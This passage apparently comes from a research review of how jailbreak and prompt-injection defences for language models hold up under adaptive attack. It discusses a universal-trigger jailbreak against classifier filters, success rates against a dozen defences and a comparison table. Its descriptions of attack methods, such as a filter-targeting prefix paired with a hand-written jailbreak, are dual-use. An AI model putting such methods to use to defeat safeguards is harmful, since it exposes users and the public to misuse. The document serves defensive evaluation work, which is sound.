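| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 39 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 72 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 39 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 59 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 58 | 71 |

The other five of the 12 defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's ASR on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%, and RPO's reached 98% on a different benchmark. The attack on StruQ worked in every case tested. Data Sentinel had reported almost no missed attacks, but attackers could still make the model do their task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. Circuit breakers, which had held GCG to 2.5% on Llama 3, had an ASR of 100%. That result is more damaging than the earlier one by Schwinn and Geisler, because these prompts were text that any user could type.

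Some of the collapse is smaller than it looks, because the defenses added little protection even against the fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced that attack's success rate. Spotlighting reduced it to 1% on another model, but that model had been trained with MetaSecAlign, and the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time there without Spotlighting.

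Some defences did help. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to just under 50%, a difference too large to be chance with 80 test cases. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger attack budget would defeat the defences there too, but they didn't test this. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed on Gemini.

People were at least as effective as the automated search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and for every challenge, at least one participant succeeded. In the 29 settings that both attacked, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because the search had a single run of up to 800 queries in each setting, while there could be hundreds of participants. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded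 in 75%. Participants weren't told that defences might be in place, so they broke the defences without designing attacks specifically for them.

The study provides mostly indirect evidence about universal triggers. Ten of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and the attackers usually tailored readable text to a single case, using GCG only against RPO. Only one of the 12, circuit breakers, works by changing how the model represents harmful content, so the study provides little evidence about hijacking suppression or detectors that read activations. It does show that a low ASR in a designer's own test is weak evidence that a defence works.

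Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, and to release it in a form that other people can easily attack. They want human testers to know how the defence works. They also checked every successful attack by hand, because automated attackers learn to fool the model that grades the answers. In their view, surviving automated attacks is necessary but can't show that a defence is robust.

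They also set no limit on the attacker's computing, and would not call a defence secure if a day on a GPU cluster could beat it. Bayoumi and colleagues instead aim to make attacks require more computing. That aim is reasonable for attacks that have to be built afresh for every request, but less so for universal triggers, because once one person has run the search, everyone else can copy the string.

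### What has held up since

Later tests of fixed defences have mostly had similar results. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), guards that blocked a fixed attack almost every time failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker adapted.

The defences that have most clearly held up take the decision away from the language model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups, using an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The exception used ordinary program code to check answers before the user saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves that untrusted text cannot authorise an action in its system, and all 12 attempts to make it do so failed.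 The same system's text-based protection, which has no proof, stopped 94% of attacks at first and 87% after attackers adapted.

Defences like these don't transfer easily to jailbreaks. A program can look for a password it already knows or refuse an unauthorised payment, but there is no comparable rule for recognising harmful advice about chemistry. Even for agents, it is not yet known whether monitors that check an agent's actions would withstand a strong attack optimised against them, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which sets out a test protocol in response to Nasr and colleagues.

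*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were then protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifiers had looked like the best counterexample among jailbreak defences because they had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people. The automated attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. Against GPT-5's input classifier, it took 800,000 queries and cost $210.

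The attack produced a universal trigger in the strict sense, a fixed prefix that also worked on questions it had not been built for. The prefix targeted the filter, while a separate hand-written jailbreak got past the model's own refusals. The attackers had no access to weights or classifier scores, so keeping these private protects less than the failures of transferred GCG suffixes suggested.

The price is misleadingly low because the method took months to develop and the test accounts were exempt from bans. An ordinary account would have collected a huge number of flags and probably been closed. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that providers look for patterns across many queries as well as judging each exchange separately.

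Months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the attack with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models and found that it still got past the latest deployed classifier 92 to 100% of the time. The models lost less than 5% of their capability, whereas earlier attacks on these filters had made the model much less accurate, which gave the defender some protection even when the filter failed.

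More recent outside tests are better for the defenders. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and no universal jailbreak was found for less than an estimated $14,000. The estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were under $300 each. Some defences therefore cost far more to break than others, although the sceptics are right that fixed defences rarely survive a determined attacker for long.

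### What a sound test needs

A test should begin with a threat model that specifies what the attacker can see, what they know about the defence, what resources they have, and what counts as success. Saying that a defence "withstands GCG" could mean three very different things: that old suffixes no longer work, that new ones built on the defended model don't work, or that a search designed around the defence found no working suffix.

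A defence should be tested on triggers and harmful instructions that were not used to develop it. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested hijacking suppression on 1,500 prompts, but took the instructions from the same two collections they had used to study hijacking. The test should also include kinds of attack that were not used in development, since new suffixes found by the same search method may resemble the old ones.

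The undefended model also has to follow the test instructions often enough for a defence to make a measurable difference. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped two standard collections of instructions because their undefended models refused nearly everything in them, with ASRs of 0.7% and 2.2%, so even a defence that did nothing would have scored very well on either.

A study should test the mitigation against attackers who know the defence and have a stated budget, and show how their success grows with that budget. Such tests are practical on modest hardware, since the eight full adaptive runs by Bayoumi and colleagues took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card. When they repeated one attack with a new random seed, the total number of successes was the same, but about a quarter of the individual requests had a different outcome. One run can therefore give a fair estimate of the overall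 success rate without reliably showing which requests are safe.

A mitigation should be tested against several kinds of attack, including both prefixes and suffixes. Detectors are seldom tested this way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 20 detectors, including their own MTK, and considered adaptive attacks relevant to 16. They credit only four of those 16 with resisting adaptive attacks, and only two of the four, MTK and one other, with also letting through harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

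A mitigation's designers should not be its only testers, even if they are honest and try hard. They tend to think of the attacks their design already handles, and they have less reason than outsiders to keep going after an attack fails. JBShield and the Constitutional Classifiers both looked much stronger before outsiders attacked them.

A test also has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. Adding defences often worsens the trade-off between the two. In the study by Bayoumi and colleagues, a safety reminder lowered ASR on Qwen by 11.7 points for every extra point of false refusals, while their full defence lowered it by only 2.9 points for every extra point.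 Comparisons are fairest when the defences are adjusted to refuse the same share of harmless requests.

Finally, a test should report how much effort a successful attack takes and how much it achieves. Cunningham and colleagues found that universal jailbreaks took people 27 hours on average against Anthropic's two-classifier system, and the only one found against its exchange classifier took 100 hours. A plain count of successes would not show that difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A universal trigger would score high on breadth and ease of use.

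### Three calculations

Suppose a defence is attacked 100 times and every attack fails. If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%$$

If every attack attempt fails, the 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive failures. The 12 failed attempts in *Composable Trust for Language Models* are by themselves consistent with a success rate as high as 22%, so the paper's proof matters much more than its trials.

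When testing universal triggers, 100 failed attempts with one suffix on different requests show that this suffix is weak, but they provide almost no evidence about other suffixes. To learn about suffixes in general, the tester needs to try many that were built separately. Even then, the limit applies only to attacks like those tested. A better-designed attack exposed a weakness in JBShield that more repetitions of the old attack could not have exposed.

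The second calculation concerns repeated tries. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Rates of this size are realistic for current models. Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in breaking AI models, held one in November 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports success rates per attempt from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to 11.4% for the easiest. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries against the hardest model, and a 70% chance in 10 tries against the easiest.

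The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. If the 1% average arose because one request in 100 always gets an answer and the others never do, 100 tries at a given request would be no better than one. Success also varies between attackers. According to the tracker, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever succeeded, so most people's chances were far below the average and a few people's were far above it. With universal triggers, dependence between attempts can help the attacker, because a string that works on one request is likely to work on others.

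The third calculation shows why a detector with good headline figures may be of little use by itself. Let $r$ be the share of prompts that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks the detector catches and $f$ its false alarm rate. The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{d\,r}{d\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts would flag 95 attacks and 49,995 harmless prompts, so only about 0.2% of flagged prompts would be attacks. Sending the flagged prompts through a second detector with the same rates and independent errors would leave about 90 attacks among 2,590 flagged prompts, or 3.5%. A single detector with the same detection rate but a false alarm rate of 0.05% would raise the share to 16%.

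Counting flags by account helps more. An honest user who sends 100 prompts to the 5% detector will average five flags, and would almost never reach 30 by chance. Someone searching for a trigger through the provider's service may send hundreds of thousands of prompts, many of which will be flagged. But some honest users, such as a toxicologist whose questions all look alarming, will also collect flags quickly. An attacker who builds a trigger on a downloaded model may need only a handful of prompts, so counting would not catch them.

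### Testing the mechanism as well as the outcome

Anyone who proposes a defence based on an explanation is claiming both that it stops attacks and that it does so by weakening a particular mechanism. A low attack success rate supports only the first claim, since even random vectors stopped some jailbreaks in the steering study by Ball and colleagues.

To test the second claim, researchers should run the same attacks with and without the defence and measure the mechanism each time. For example, 200 attacks might work on the undefended model and 20 of them might still work on the defended one. For hijacking suppression, researchers would measure the suffix's dominance at the template tokens and the refusal component.

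- If dominance falls to an ordinary level and refusal recovers in nearly all of the 180 stopped attacks, but in few of the 20 survivors, the explanation has passed.
- If dominance falls equally in all 200, the survivors probably have another way of getting an answer.
- If dominance hardly changes in the 180, the defence works for some reason that its designers have not identified. It may still be useful, but the explanation gives no grounds for expecting it to work on new triggers.

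A test must compare runs of the same prompt with and without the mitigation. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes that work on more requests hijack more strongly, even on requests the model refuses, so an attack on an undefended model can fail despite strong hijacking.

Attackers should then try to succeed without using the mechanism. If they can, the defence has blocked one kind of attack but not another. Some defences have already failed this kind of test. When Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 only to withstand removal of the refusal direction, GCG suffixes still worked against it. The attack that beat JBShield kept the model's toxic score below the threshold and still got answers.

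The studies of hijacking suppression and TERM include no such attack. Such an attack would be a demanding test of hijacking suppression in particular, because prefixes may not need strong hijacking. If suppression failed, that would mean the explanation behind it covers too few triggers to protect a model, though GCG suffixes could still work in the way it describes.

### The main defences compared

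The table below orders the defences by the hardest test each has faced. "Designers" means that only the people who proposed the defence ran adaptive attacks on it. The ASRs come from different models and attacks, so small differences between rows mean nothing.

| Defence | Hardest test so far | Attacks tested | Highest ASR (%) | Known cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking suppression | Static | GCG only | 24 | Up to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval |
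| TERM | Static | Seven kinds | 32 | Up to 3.8 points on GSM8K |
| ReFAT | New attacks on the defended model | Several kinds | 22 | Up to 0.7 points on MMLU |
| DeepRefusal | New attacks on the defended model | Several kinds | 74 | Refuses 28.5% of harmless requests that look harmful |
| Layered prompt and output checks | Ten tries by an attacker not told of the defence | Readable prompts | 45 | 10 to 18 points more false refusals |
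| AttentionSwitch | Adaptive, designers | Nine kinds | 15 on average | 3.6 to 6.4 points more false refusals |
| Snare | Adaptive, designers | Suffixes and readable prompts | 30, or 21 if traced prompts are blocked | Up to 4.2 points on MMLU |
| MTK | Adaptive, designers | Ten kinds | 19 | 5% false alarms |
| RTV | Adaptive, designers | Nine kinds | 7 | 5% false alarms |
| JBShield | Adaptive, outsiders | Nine kinds | 53 | Flags most harmless prompts in jailbreak wording on two models |
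| Circuit breakers | Adaptive, outsiders | Several kinds | 100 | False refusals up from 4% to 38.5% on one test set |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Adaptive, outsiders | Many kinds | 92 to 100 | Refuses about 0.05% of traffic |
| Erase-and-check | Mathematical proof | Every suffix up to a set length | Whatever its filter misses | More false alarms than the filter alone |

For the Constitutional Classifiers, the attack success rate is the share of harmful exchanges that got past the filter. For RTV and MTK, it was measured only on suffixes built to evade them. RTV also misses many of the readable prompts that PAIR generates.

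All three defences that outsiders attacked with full effort did badly, and only its designers have attacked RTV, which has the lowest figure. The remaining defences might fail too, but three failures out of three overstates the risk for an average defence, because outsiders choose well-known targets and failed attempts to break a defence are hard to publish. FAR.AI's leaderboard is useful partly because it also reports the models that withstood attack.

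The ASR column is also a poor guide for a provider choosing a defence. To beat the Constitutional Classifiers, an attacker needs an elaborate automated search and accounts that nobody closes. Suffixes from an ordinary GCG run get through hijacking suppression up to a quarter of the time, without being designed to. The classifiers are therefore the better protection today, despite their higher ASR. Among the defences based on an explanation of how triggers work, RTV and MTK have the best evidence so far. The most useful next step for either would be an attack by people who gain from breaking it.

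### From small open models to the frontier

Most academic results come from open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Researchers need the weights to study activations, and small models let them run thousands of attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Derya and Sunar tested RTV on only one model, with 8 billion. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are more capable, have had much more safety training, and usually run with filters.

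An attack's success rate on one group of models doesn't predict its success rate on the other. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) ran the same attack on six models. It succeeded 100% of the time on Vicuna, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, 44% on Claude Sonnet 4, 9% on GPT-4o and 2% on Llama 2. Llama 2, the most resistant, is a small open model from 2023, so neither size nor age would have predicted the order.

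Large models can still be easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found attack success rates of 98 to 100% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent open-weight model, and a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. Rates are much lower on the best-guarded models. In Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, the chance that a single attempt would succeed was 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are for jailbreaks in general. Universal GCG strings built on small models would probably succeed less often, since they transferred poorly to GPT-5.

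The mechanism is more likely than the numbers to carry over to frontier models. These are generally thought to be transformers too. If so, a suffix can still influence the reply only through attention, and something has to turn a harmful request into a refusal. But the details could differ a good deal. For example, the largest model in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* seemed to spread refusal over more attention heads than the smaller ones did. Developers who had tuned a defence on a small model would have to measure and adjust it again, and it might reduce utility more if it had to act on more heads.

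A failure on a small model is more informative than a success. If attackers with full access to an 8-billion-parameter model can get past a detector and still get harmful answers, the detector's designers have no good reason to expect it to work on a larger model. The larger model may be protected instead by the fact that attackers can't see its weights, but that protection is incomplete. In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to frontier systems.

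Success on a small model mainly shows that a defence is worth testing on a large one. Developers of closed models are in the best position to run that test, since they have the weights, the ordinary traffic needed to measure false refusals, and staff who can attack the defended model. They would also have to repeat the test as attackers get better models. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and an attacker at the end of 2026 can use a much stronger model.
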